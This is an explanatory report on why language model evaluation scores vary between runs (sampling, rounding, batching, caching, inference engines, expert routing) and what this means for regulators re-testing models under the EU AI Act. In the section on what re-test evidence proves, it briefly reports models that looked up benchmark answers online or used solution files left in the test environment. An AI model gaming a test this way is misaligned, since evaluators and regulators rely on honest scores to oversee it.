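# Nondeterminism and run-to-run variance in language model evaluations as a problem of evidence

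## What is in dispute when a re-test disagrees with a developer's result?

In a language model evaluation, someone gives the model a set of tasks, scores the results and reports a figure, often the percentage of attempts that succeed. Developers run such tests on their own models, and some regulators now have the power to run them too. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) lists at least three parties that may evaluate a general-purpose model under the European Union's AI Act: the model's provider, the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that supervises such models) and independent experts acting for the Office. Paskov and colleagues thought it plausible that results would lead the Office to demand information or safety measures, to order a model off the market or, in extreme cases, to impose a fine.

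A re-test is an evaluation by a regulator, or by its expert, of a model that the developer has already tested. The two results can differ without either party having made a mistake, because the same language model can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. A run is one complete execution of an evaluation, or of one task in it, from first prompt to score. The parties also have no settled practice to rely on. NIST, the American standards institute, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments that closed in March 2026, that consistent practices for the validity and reproducibility of AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

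### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. Software then picks one token, appends it to the text and feeds the longer text back to the model. This process repeats for each token in the answer until the model produces a stop signal or the answer reaches a length limit.

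The pick is usually a random draw. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most probable token. If token i has score z_i, its probability at temperature T is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, these become about 78%, 20% and 2%. At 0 the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the software always takes the most probable token. Two other settings limit which tokens can be drawn. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p.

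Small differences between runs grow, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. If two runs differ at the twentieth token, they continue different texts from then on. Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random draw, but outputs can still vary. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns of this in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) and gives the way a provider batches requests as one cause. Nondeterminism is the general name for getting different outputs from the same model, input and settings.

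### What gets tested

The International Network defines an evaluation as a set of tasks presented to a model, and a capability evaluation as one that aims to measure what the model can do in a certain area. The simplest capability evaluations consist of questions with known answers. Those that matter most for cyber risk give the model a job, such as breaking into a practice server, and let it work as an agent that issues a command, reads the output and decides on the next command. A model on its own only produces text, so it needs software called a scaffold to give it tools, memory and a loop of steps. The harness around the scaffold sets up the tasks, runs the model or agent and scores the outcome.

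A score therefore depends on the whole test setup, including the model. Even routine choices in the harness can change it. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 507 business tasks, with twenty attempts at each. It scores an attempt by comparing the final state of a database with the expected state, and counts model connection errors and other system errors as failed attempts. An evaluator who reran those attempts instead would tend to report a higher success rate for the same agent.

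The International Network's guide advises regulators to copy some parts of a developer's arrangement but not necessarily all of them. The guide is written mainly for simpler evaluations than agent tests, though it says that its practices apply to many of those as well. It advises evaluators always to use the same scoring criteria, so that they compare the outputs and not the judges, but it allows prompts and settings to differ. If the purpose is to learn what a model is capable of, an evaluator learns little from a prompt that suits the model badly and has good reason to look for a better one. A regulator who follows this advice will sometimes get a different figure from the developer's because it deliberately chose a different prompt or settings.

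### Three ways of counting successes

Evaluators also have a choice of what to count. Pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k of them do. If every attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@1 = p

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

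The gap between these measures can be large. An agent that succeeds one time in ten has a pass@10 of about 65%, while one that succeeds nine times in ten has a pass^8 of 43%.

The right measure depends on how much a single failure matters. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, introduced pass^k because such work needs consistency, and a customer whose booking goes wrong is not helped by the bookings that went right. Pass@k suits code generation, where automatic tests can pick out a good program from several bad ones. It also suits measuring the risk from an attacker who can easily keep trying.

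Nobody observes p itself, so evaluators estimate these quantities from a finite number of runs. With c successes in n runs of a task, the estimators in *τ-bench* are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n; the results are then averaged over the tasks. Take three successes in five runs. There are ten ways to choose two runs of the five. Nine of those pairs contain at least one success, and three contain two, so the estimate of pass@2 is 90% and the estimate of pass^2 is 30%. *One Success Isn't Reliability* also gives a simpler formula for pass^k, which raises the observed success rate to the power k. On these same five runs it yields 36%. Two parties could thus report different figures from one and the same log, with no randomness involved at all.

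A success rate averaged over tasks also doesn't show whether an agent gets the same result each time it attempts a task. An agent that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 50%, and so does an agent that solves every task half of the time. But pass@2, the chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds, is 50% for the first agent and 75% for the second, while pass^2, the chance that both attempts succeed, is 50% for the first and 25% for the second.

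Published results often omit the information a reader would need to notice run-to-run variance. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which ran each of 500 tasks ten times, many papers report only pass@1, too often from a single run, and too rarely state how many runs produced the figure.

### Repeatability, reproducibility and validity

Repeatability is agreement between results that the same party obtains with the same set-up, and reproducibility is agreement between results that different parties obtain with their own set-ups. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, the standard dictionary of measurement science, makes a similar distinction (Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology [JCGM], 2012). Repeatability requires the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location, over a short period. Reproducibility involves different locations,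 operators and measuring systems, and the procedures may differ too. The vocabulary also defines an intermediate case, called intermediate precision, in which the procedure and location stay the same over a longer period but other conditions, such as the operators, may change. A developer that repeats its own test some months later with new staff is roughly in that position.

Validity, meaning whether the evaluation measures what it is supposed to measure, is a separate matter. Results can agree with each other and still be wrong. If a scaffold cuts every attempt short before the agent has had time to finish, the score will be low on every run, and repeating the test will not correct it. JCGM calls this kind of error systematic because it stays constant or varies predictably across repeated measurements. Random error varies unpredictably, and averaging over more runs reduces it.

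The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice uses the word "reproducibility" differently. Providers can voluntarily follow the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. According to the European Commission, the chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models. The glossary of the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines reproducibility as the ability to obtain consistent results "using the same input data, computational techniques, code, and model evaluation conditions", so that others can validate, reproduce or improve on them.

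This definition of reproducibility is much narrower than the one used in metrology, because the people may change but the data, code and conditions may not. It is closer to what metrologists call repeatability, except that the operator may differ. Paskov and colleagues had proposed an almost identical definition in 2024. They used a separate term, portability, for the ability of different institutions to run an evaluation on their own hardware, which does not guarantee that the results will match. Neither text has a specific term for agreement between parties who built their set-ups separately.

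A regulator that uses its own scaffold and gets a higher score than the developer has not shown that the developer's evaluation was irreproducible in the Code's sense, because the conditions were different. The developer might even prove that the evaluation was reproducible by pointing to an outside team that ran its code and got the same score. The regulator would do better to argue about validity. Under the Code, internal validity means that results are as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting and free from methodological shortcomings. One way the Code suggests showing this is to re-run evaluations several times under different conditions and in different environments, both of which its definition of reproducibility holds fixed. External validity means that the results can stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test. The Code also requires providers to use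 state-of-the-art elicitation, meaning technical work such as better prompts, tools and scaffolds that brings out what a model can do. A regulator's higher score may be evidence that the developer did too little elicitation.

If the regulator runs the developer's own code on the same data under the same conditions, the Code's definition applies directly. But the glossary gives no numerical threshold for "consistent", so someone must decide how much two results can differ and still be consistent.

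### An invented case

Suppose a developer tests a model on ten cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, and records 2 successes in 50 attempts, a rate of 4%. A regulator re-tests the same model on the same tasks, again with five attempts at each, and records 9 successes, a rate of 18%. A legal duty applies at a success rate of 10%. The developer maintains that the duty does not apply, while the regulator relies on the re-test in enforcement proceedings.

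The case and the limit are invented. A reader cannot tell from the totals how the successes are distributed across the ten tasks, or whether the two parties used the same scaffold and settings.

### What the evidence may be offered to prove

A regulator could put such a re-test before a tribunal in support of quite different propositions, and variation between runs bears differently on each.

The developer might want to prove only that the model can do a given task at all. One genuine success is enough to support that claim, and failures in later runs do little to weaken it. The dispute is more likely to be about whether the success was genuine. For example, the International Network lists models that searched for benchmark answers online or found solution files left in the test environment. A claim that the model cannot do the task is much more affected by chance because, as *A Hierarchical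 Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out, observing no successes does not establish that the true probability of success is zero.

Or the regulator might want to prove that the model succeeds more often than the law's limit. Run-to-run variation is central to this claim, because the claim is about the success rate over an indefinite number of attempts, and fifty attempts are only a sample. More attempts would not remove what JCGM calls definitional uncertainty, which arises because the definition of the thing being measured has limited detail. "A success rate of 10%" is an example. Unless the rule specifies the tasks, the scaffold, the effort allowed and the way of averaging, two careful evaluators can measure different rates and both be right.

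Finally, the regulator might allege that the developer's reported figure was wrong, which can mean several things. If the allegation is that the developer never observed 2 successes in 50, the evidence is in the developer's logs, and a re-test adds little, whether or not its results vary between runs. If the allegation is that 4% was a poor estimate of the model's true rate, chance affects both sets of runs, and the tribunal needs to know how large a gap chance could produce between them. If the allegation is that the developer's method was bad, for example because its scaffold limited the model's performance, the regulator has to separate the effect of the method from ordinary variation between runs.

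A gap between two scores does not on its own show which test was at fault, or whether either was. The International Network tells outside evaluators to check early that their results are broadly consistent with the developer's and to investigate substantial discrepancies, because the copy of the model they are testing may be running in a degraded state. Even if the model's rate is found to be over the limit, the developer can have honestly reported what it saw.

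## Why does the same prompt produce different outputs?

Random sampling causes most of the variation that ordinary users see, and an evaluator can switch it off by setting the temperature to 0. The remaining variation comes from rounding errors, which depend on the hardware, the software and what else the server is running at the time. An evaluator who uses the model over the internet cannot see or control most of these factors.

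### Temperature and seeds

The formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities is known as the softmax. Dividing one token's probability by another's gives

p_i / p_j = exp((z_i − z_j) / T)

so the odds between two tokens depend only on the gap between their scores, and a lower temperature magnifies that gap. Take three tokens with scores of 5.0, 4.9 and 3.0. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are 49.0%, 44.4% and 6.6%. At 0.2 they are 62.2%, 37.8% and almost nothing. The lower temperature has all but eliminated the third token, while the two leaders still compete.

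*Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much sampling matters. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every repeat of a prompt to OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini produced a new text. At a temperature of 0, the number of distinct texts was 24% of the number of runs, or about seven in thirty. The preprint is small and inconsistently describes the other model it tested, so it supports only the broad conclusion that sampling accounts for most, but not all, of the variety.

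The random draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, a program that computes a random-looking sequence of numbers from a starting number called the seed. The same seed always produces the same sequence. Suppose the next number is 0.4895. With the probabilities above and a temperature of 1, the software picks the first token for any number below 0.490, so it picks the first token here. A repeat run with the same seed draws the same number and picks the first token again, but if that token's probability has fallen to 0.489, the software picks the second token instead.

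A seed fixes the random numbers used in sampling, but not the probabilities being sampled from. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a paper on randomness in AI agents, similarly distinguishes sampling, which seeding addresses, from arithmetic, whose repeatability depends on the serving system. Even with a fixed seed, a change in the order of computation can alter the random number generator's sequence, as Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. At a temperature of 0, there is no random draw, so a seed cannot reduce any remaining variation.

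### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most numbers in a format called floating point, which keeps a limited number of significant digits, and they round the result of each operation to fit. For example, a computer that keeps three digits might add 1230, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1234, rounds that to 1230, and ends up with 1230 again after adding the second 4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 8, then 1238, which it rounds to 1240. So in floating point, unlike in ordinary arithmetic, (a + b) + c may not equal a + (b + c).

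Language models usually run in 16-bit formats, which are fast but imprecise. The common BF16 format has 7 bits for the digits after the leading one, compared with 10 in FP16, also a common 16-bit format, and 23 in 32-bit FP32. In BF16 the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Yuan and colleagues give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the two small numbers are added first, they make 0.0043, and the total of 1.0043 rounds up to 1.0078. If 1 and 0.0016 are added first, their sum rounds down to 1, and so does the final total. In FP32 both orders give the same result. Longer sums can have many more possible results. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, Horace He took eight numbers that should add up to exactly zero, shuffled them 10,000 times and got 102 different totals.

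A language model's scores come from many such sums, each feeding into the next. In the example with scores of 5.0 and 4.9, an error that lowers the first by 0.06 and raises the second by 0.06 puts the second token ahead. At a temperature of 0, the model then picks the second token instead of the first, which changes the rest of the text. Yuan and colleagues show a real case in which two answers to the same question matched until the model had to choose between "know" and "have". In one run "know" led by 49.75% to 43.91%, and in the other "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%.

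Such flips in a model's preferred token happen only when its top two scores are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small model's preferred token at 32,640 positions when it processed the same text alone and in a batch of 32. In FP16, the preferred token changed at 62 positions, all among the 4.3% where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart. When they ran the text alone twice, nothing changed.

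The size of the disturbance depends on the number format. In another comparison on one GPU, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty counted 320 flips in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32. The typical disturbance was eight times as large in BF16 as in FP16, as expected from BF16's three fewer bits of precision. The BF16 flips affected about one in a hundred of the 32,640 tokens. If flips were independent, a 100-token answer would have a 63% chance of containing at least one, so even this low rate can change most long answers. The model had only half a billion parameters, and flips may be more or less common in larger models.

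Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured token probabilities rather than comparing finished text. They ran prompts fifty times on four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters and on four kinds of processor, including Huawei's. Probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly changed between runs, while those between roughly 0.1 and 0.9 changed noticeably. This follows from the softmax function. With two candidate tokens, a small change d in the gap between their scores changes the first token's probability p by about p(1 − p)d. If d is 0.1, a probability of 50% changes by about 2.5 percentage points and one of 99% by about 0.1.

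Fu and colleagues infer that rounding also affects text generated at temperatures above 0. This is true in principle, because rounding slightly changes the probability of each token. But they did not measure test scores, and since the software already picks tokens at random at these temperatures, the slightly different probabilities probably add little to the differences between runs.

### Why server load matters

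A computer that performs the same additions in the same order makes the same rounding errors every time. Rounding therefore changes a result from one run to the next only if something changes the order of the additions.

Most language models run on GPUs, processors that perform thousands of computations in parallel. Some GPU programs add up the results in whatever order the computations finish, but according to Thinking Machines Lab, the forward pass, which turns the text so far into scores for the next token, normally does not. The lab therefore disagrees with a common explanation, that outputs vary because results are added in order of arrival, and quotes a passage in which Yuan and colleagues give it. The lab's article includes a short test that multiplies the same two matrices a thousand times on a GPU and checks that every result is identical to the last bit.

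On this account, the batch size changes the order of addition. A server groups requests from different users and processes them together, because a GPU handles large batches more efficiently. Each matrix multiplication consists of many long sums. When the batch is large, there are enough sums for every GPU core to work on whole ones. When it is small, some cores would sit idle, so the software may split each sum across several cores and combine the results. This changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding, so the calculation is not batch-invariant.

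The server would give the same answer if it received exactly the same batch of requests again. But users do not know who else is sending requests, and traffic changes from second to second. When a developer and a regulator test through the same public service on different days, other customers' traffic is an input that neither of them chose or recorded.

Thinking Machines Lab tested this explanation on Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The company then repeated the experiment with batch-invariant versions of the kernels, the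 small programs that carry out each operation on the GPU. These versions run more slowly, but all 1,000 outputs were identical.

The experiment is persuasive because its second arm changed only the kernels, and this removed all of the variation. However, it tested one prompt on one model and counted distinct texts rather than correct answers. The first split, between Queens and New York City, would not have changed the score on a question about Feynman's birthplace, since Queens is part of New York City. Most of the variety arose later, as 992 texts were still identical after the 103rd token but no more than 78 were identical to the end.

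Other evidence fits the batch explanation, including the finding by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty that a text processed alone gives the same result each time. They also warn that a developer who tests a server with prompts of a single length could find that its outputs repeat perfectly and wrongly assume the same for other lengths. On one GPU, about half of the positions they examined showed some disturbance when the text was 256 tokens long, and none did when it was 512 tokens long, whatever the batch size. At 384 tokens, the disturbance appeared with batches of 8 and 16 but not with a batch of 32.

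Smaller batches do not reliably reduce variation. Fu and colleagues found that probabilities varied more as batches grew from 2 to 16 requests. Yuan and colleagues found more variation with batches of 8 than with batches of 32, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the size of the disturbance barely changed between batches of 2 and 64. The three studies used different models, hardware and software, any of which could explain the disagreement.

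### What the server remembers

Outputs can vary even when a server handles one request at a time, so batching cannot be the whole explanation. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) traces some of this variation to prefix caching. When a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one, many servers reuse the intermediate results they stored for that text. This saves a lot of computation with agents, which send their whole history back to the model at every step. But stored and recomputed results can differ because the server may add the same numbers in a different order.

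The experiment ran eighty tool-using tasks of several turns each, sending requests one at a time with the model, seed, request order and temperature of 0 held fixed. With prefix caching off, repeated runs matched in every token and every reported probability, in all ten configurations. With caching on, the cached and recomputed runs of a 7-billion-parameter model diverged in 37.4% of the tasks. When the model's weights were compressed to four bits each, a common way to run models on cheap hardware, the figure rose to 82.5%.

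Those two percentages compare caching with no caching. Repeated runs with caching on also differed from each other, because one of the two serving programs kept whole conversations in memory and reused the most similar one. With that program's default settings and the four-bit model, between 20.0% and 28.7% of tasks diverged from run to run, depending on the order of the tasks. Restoring the cache to the same state before each run eliminated the differences.

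Anyone who knew what the server had stored could therefore predict its output, but the request alone did not contain that information. A regulator who sends a developer's exact prompts to a freshly started server has not recreated the developer's test if the developer's server had been running for hours. On a separate set of school mathematics problems, some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable net change in accuracy.

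### Different hardware and number formats

A developer and a regulator will often use different machines. Yuan and colleagues measured how much that could change a score by running four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters at a temperature of 0 in twelve set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They calculated the standard deviation of the twelve accuracy scores. Their tests included AIME'24, which has 30 problems from a mathematics competition, and MATH500, which has 500 mathematics problems. The table gives the standard deviations in percentage points.

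| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

A standard deviation of 9.15 points across twelve scores means that the best and worst are at least 17.5 points apart, or six or more questions on a 30-question test. The two DeepSeek models are reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer and so have many more tokens at which a flip can occur.

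AIME'24 exaggerates the effect, though, because it is so short that one question is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500 the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points, or about five questions in 500. More than 90% of its answers differed in wording somewhere across the twelve set-ups, but most of these differences did not change the result. The models were also small, and Yuan and colleagues note that models above 70 billion parameters might behave differently. The pattern across number formats is better supported, since variation in FP32 was close to zero for every model on both tests.

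Yuan and colleagues also tested random sampling at a temperature of 0.7, averaging scores over many runs. For the model with the 9.15-point figure, the standard deviation across six set-ups in BF16 was 1.7 points on AIME'24 with 16 runs per question and 0.4 points with 64. Ordinary sampling noise probably explains much of this spread. Yuan and colleagues attribute it largely to limited precision, which is doubtful because FP32 eliminated the spread at a temperature of 0 but left 0.7 points here with 64 runs, more than BF16 did. Whatever the cause, averaging over many sampled runs gave a far steadier score than a single run at a temperature of 0.

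Two tests of the same model can use different number formats without anyone choosing this. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) note in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* that a default setting may cause serving software to load the model in BF16 on one machine and FP16 on another. They compared the two formats at a temperature of 0 on models of 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, and between 49% and 100% of prompts produced different texts. Repeated runs within either format were identical. In one model, about half of the answers that diverged did so where the top two tokens had exactly equal scores in BF16.

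Switching from BF16 to FP16 changed whether one 3-billion-parameter model answered correctly on 19 of 100 school mathematics problems. It got 9 of them right only in BF16 and 10 only in FP16, so its total score barely moved, from 27% to 28%. A developer testing in one format and a regulator testing in the other could each get the same answers on every repeat and report almost the same score, yet disagree about whether the model solved one problem in five. The choice of format would matter much more in a dispute about whether a model can do one particular task than in a dispute about its average score. How often answers change varies a good deal between models. For another model of about the same size, which solved 66% of the problems, only 2% of answers changed between right and wrong.

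### Different inference software

An inference engine is the program that loads a model and generates text from it. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) counted 200 such engines. They also surveyed 35,000 machine learning papers and found that authors rarely report which one they used. They then ran five open models on five engines and a reference program, using the same weights, prompts, GPU and 16-bit precision, setting the temperature to 0 and sending one request at a time.

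In the worst case, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 78.5% on a set of school mathematics problems with the reference program and 61.9% with an engine called Ollama. Rounding is unlikely to explain all of this 16.6-point gap. On a science test, the same model's answers were on average more than 9,000 tokens shorter with Ollama. Pape and colleagues attribute the differences between engines partly to default settings that an evaluator could correct. Without Ollama, the gap on the mathematics problems shrinks to about 5 points. Another model's scores on those problems differed by no more than 0.1 points across all the engines.

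Repeating a test would seldom have revealed these gaps. Pape and colleagues ran each combination with twelve seeds, and on the mathematics, science and coding tests most engines gave the same score every time. An evaluator who saw twelve identical scores might reasonably conclude that the result was reliable, even though changing the engine would have moved it by several points.

*What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference* (2026) estimates that, across three models, five engines and six tests, the inference engine could account for roughly 39% of the variation in scores that a user sees at default settings. The rest came from random sampling and from differences in the engines' default generation settings. The parties to a dispute could remove both by agreeing on the settings in advance.

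### Models that route tokens to experts

Several large models, including the Qwen3-235B that Thinking Machines Lab tested, have a mixture-of-experts design. Parts of such a model contain many small networks, called experts. A component called the router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts have almost equal scores, a rounding error can change which one is chosen. The token then passes through different weights, so a tiny numerical difference can become much larger in a single step. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) warns that the choice of expert near such a tie can differ between runs or machines.

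Most of the evidence comes from training. *MoE Pretraining* (2026) compared models produced by dividing the same training job among processors in different ways. The models were equally good, but they differed about 80% as much as models trained from different random seeds, and most of their routing decisions were different. A conventional model of the same active size was far more stable. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a related problem in reinforcement learning, where one program generates text with the model and another trains the model on that text. Small numerical differences between the two programs sent some tokens to different experts, so the developers made the training program reuse the expert choices made during generation. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) identified these mismatches as the main source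 of instability in such training and adopted a similar remedy.

*Variational Routing* (2026) added slight noise to the inputs of a finished 3-billion-parameter model and found that the choice of experts was especially unstable in certain layers. Deliberate noise differs from rounding error, however, and none of this work measured how much routing adds to the variation in test scores. It may add less than the routing changes suggest, since in *MoE Pretraining*, models with more and smaller experts had much less reproducible routing, but their outputs drifted no further apart.

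Routing in a mixture-of-experts model adds no randomness of its own. The router's scores come from the same kind of arithmetic as the rest of the model, so if that arithmetic repeats exactly, the router chooses the same experts. Du and colleagues included a mixture-of-experts model in their checks, and it too repeated its outputs exactly within one number format. Qwen3-235B produced 1,000 identical texts once its kernels were batch-invariant, with its router still in place.

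## Would deterministic inference settle the matter?

Deterministic inference means running a model so that the same input always gives the same output. It could settle whether a recorded output is genuine, but not how often the model succeeds. Engineers can already achieve it on servers they control, though the model runs more slowly. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic do not promise it to customers who use models over the internet.

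### Fixing the order of addition

The forward pass adds up long lists of numbers in three operations. Normalisation rescales the numbers that represent each token, matrix multiplication combines them with the model's weights, and attention brings in information from earlier tokens. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote all three so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch size.

Normalisation was the easiest operation to make independent of batch size, because one GPU core can work out the whole sum for a token. Some cores sit idle when the batch is small, which the lab accepts because small batches finish quickly anyway. Matrix multiplication is harder because standard software switches between routines as the batch size changes. The lab used a single routine for every size, which ran about 20% slower than cuBLAS, NVIDIA's standard library.

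In attention, each sum runs over all the earlier text, which can be very long. Giving the whole sum to one core would be too slow, so the software has to split it. The usual method chooses however many pieces will keep the GPU busy. It may split a sum over 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250, but choose a different number of pieces under a different load. Always using four pieces would not solve the problem, because the boundaries would still move with the amount of text the server handles at once. The lab therefore fixed the size of the pieces. With a size of 256, the 1,000 tokens make three full pieces and one of 232, and the boundaries always fall after tokens 256, 512 and 768.

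Yuan and colleagues reduce the rounding errors without changing the order of addition. Running everything in FP32 does this, but it doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before using it in a calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32. With LayerCast, less than 3.4% of outputs diverged across batch sizes and GPU set-ups, a small fraction of the figure for BF16.

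LayerCast reproduces results nearly exactly across different machines, while batch-invariant kernels reproduce them exactly on one kind of machine. LayerCast might therefore be more useful to a regulator that cannot obtain the developer's hardware.

### What it costs and who offers it

Thinking Machines Lab timed its method on 1,000 requests of about 100 output tokens each, using an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU. The open-source inference engine vLLM took 26 seconds with its default settings and 55 seconds in the first deterministic version. A better attention kernel cut this to 42 seconds, about 62% longer than the default. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an overhead of 34.35% for SGLang, another open-source engine. The two figures come from different software, so they are only a rough guide to how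 much the technique improved.

Overhead like this matters to a company that serves millions of users, but it is much less of an obstacle for an evaluator who needs to run a test only a few times.

By late 2026 both engines offered deterministic inference, but users had to switch it on. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as beta. The page lists the models on which developers have tested the feature, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and says the feature supports NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips. An earlier edition of the page required NVIDIA's H-series or B-series chips, so the feature has become easier to use. vLLM's developers once called reproducible scheduling "almost impossible" for a live server, but vLLM's *Reproducibility* now says users can get reproducible results from one by enabling batch invariance.

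SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* lists three attention programs that work in deterministic mode, but only two also work with the engine's prefix cache on. An evaluator therefore needs to record which program the server used, as well as whether deterministic mode was on.

The commercial services promise much less. OpenAI's 2023 guide, *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter*, offers only a "best effort" to return the same result for the same seed. OpenAI also returns a system fingerprint, a code that identifies its server configuration, but the guide warns of a small chance that outputs will differ even when the seed, settings and fingerprint all match. A user in the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* reports that OpenAI now discourages using the seed in one of its interfaces, which is weak evidence that OpenAI is phasing it out. Microsoft's *Reproducible output*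 makes the same limited promise for OpenAI models on Azure, and adds that allowing longer answers generally makes them less repeatable.

According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and later models, including Claude Opus 5, return an error if a request sets the temperature to anything other than the default. The guide also states that a temperature of 0 never guaranteed identical outputs on earlier models.

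A tribunal that accepted only deterministic re-tests would reject most tests that a regulator could run through a public service. It would also reward developers for not offering a deterministic mode. The rule would work only if the regulator had the model's weights or could require the developer to run the test on its own servers.

### The limits of exact repetition

Even in deterministic mode, a server may give different results if its hardware or software changes. vLLM's reproducibility guarantee applies only to runs on the same hardware and the same vLLM version. Thinking Machines Lab likewise notes that a different GPU or software version may return a different value, although any given setup will return the same value every time.

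Results can also depend on how the model is split across GPUs. Each GPU computes part of a sum, and the software then adds the parts together. vLLM now adds them in a fixed order, but the number of parts still depends on the number of GPUs, so a developer and a regulator with different numbers of GPUs can get different rounding errors.

Software faults are another possibility. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, a blog post by a developer who writes as monishver11, describes a vLLM test that checks whether two ways of generating text give the same output at a temperature of 0. With batch invariance on, the test failed intermittently on NVIDIA's L4 GPUs and passed on other hardware. This is one post about one test, but it is a good reason to check that a server gives the same output on repeated runs before relying on the setting.

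Deterministic inference doesn't control the world outside the model. When an agent runs a command, the output may include the time of day, a website that has changed since yesterday or an error from a slow network. That output becomes part of the model's next input, so even a deterministic server can give different answers from one run to the next. Cyber evaluations are especially exposed to this because agents spend hours issuing commands to other machines.

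### Why a tribunal might want it

Exact repetition would help most in a dispute about whether a record is authentic. Suppose the regulator produces a transcript in which the model breaks into a practice server, and the developer alleges that someone edited it. An expert who resubmits the prompts on an ordinary server will probably get different text even if the transcript is genuine. On a deterministic server with the original settings, the expert should be able to reproduce a genuine transcript exactly, so any mismatch needs an explanation.

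This can also work for agents if the record includes everything the tools returned. The expert can give the model the recorded history up to each step and check whether it produces the recorded reply, without running the tools again. Changing clocks and websites don't affect this check, because the model receives their old output.

A successful replay would show that the model produced that text from that input, but not that the party had reported all of its runs. The party could try a thousand seeds, keep the fifty with the most successes and submit transcripts that all replay perfectly. The tribunal would still need to know how the party chose the seeds, and preferably that it chose them before seeing any results.

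### One output repeated many times is one observation

Deterministic inference can also make evidence look stronger than it is. The 1,000 identical texts that Thinking Machines Lab generated contain no more information about the model than one of them does. A party that reports a model solving a task in 1,000 out of 1,000 deterministic runs with the same seed has observed only one success.

A different GPU, a new software version or a slightly reworded prompt might have turned that success into a failure. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) cites research that estimated a model's performance under 100 prompt templates for the same multiple-choice test. The gap between the best and worst template averaged about 10% within a subject. Deterministic inference repeats one arbitrarily chosen result from this range, which doesn't show how wide the range is.

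Yuan and colleagues designed LayerCast to make results repeatable, but they would rather evaluators with enough computing power sample at a temperature above 0, run the test several times and report the average with error bars. They recommend FP32 for those who have the computing power for only one run at a temperature of 0.

### How temperature 0 can change the quantity measured

Evaluators often set the temperature to 0 to reduce variation. Miller (2024), whose argument Didenko and colleagues summarise, warns that this may only move the variation elsewhere or bias the result. His example is a true/false test in which the model answers each question with a single token.

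Let x be the probability that the model answers a question correctly at temperature 1. Over many attempts, its average score on that question approaches x. At temperature 0, it always gives its more probable answer, so it scores 1 if x is above one half and 0 if x is below.

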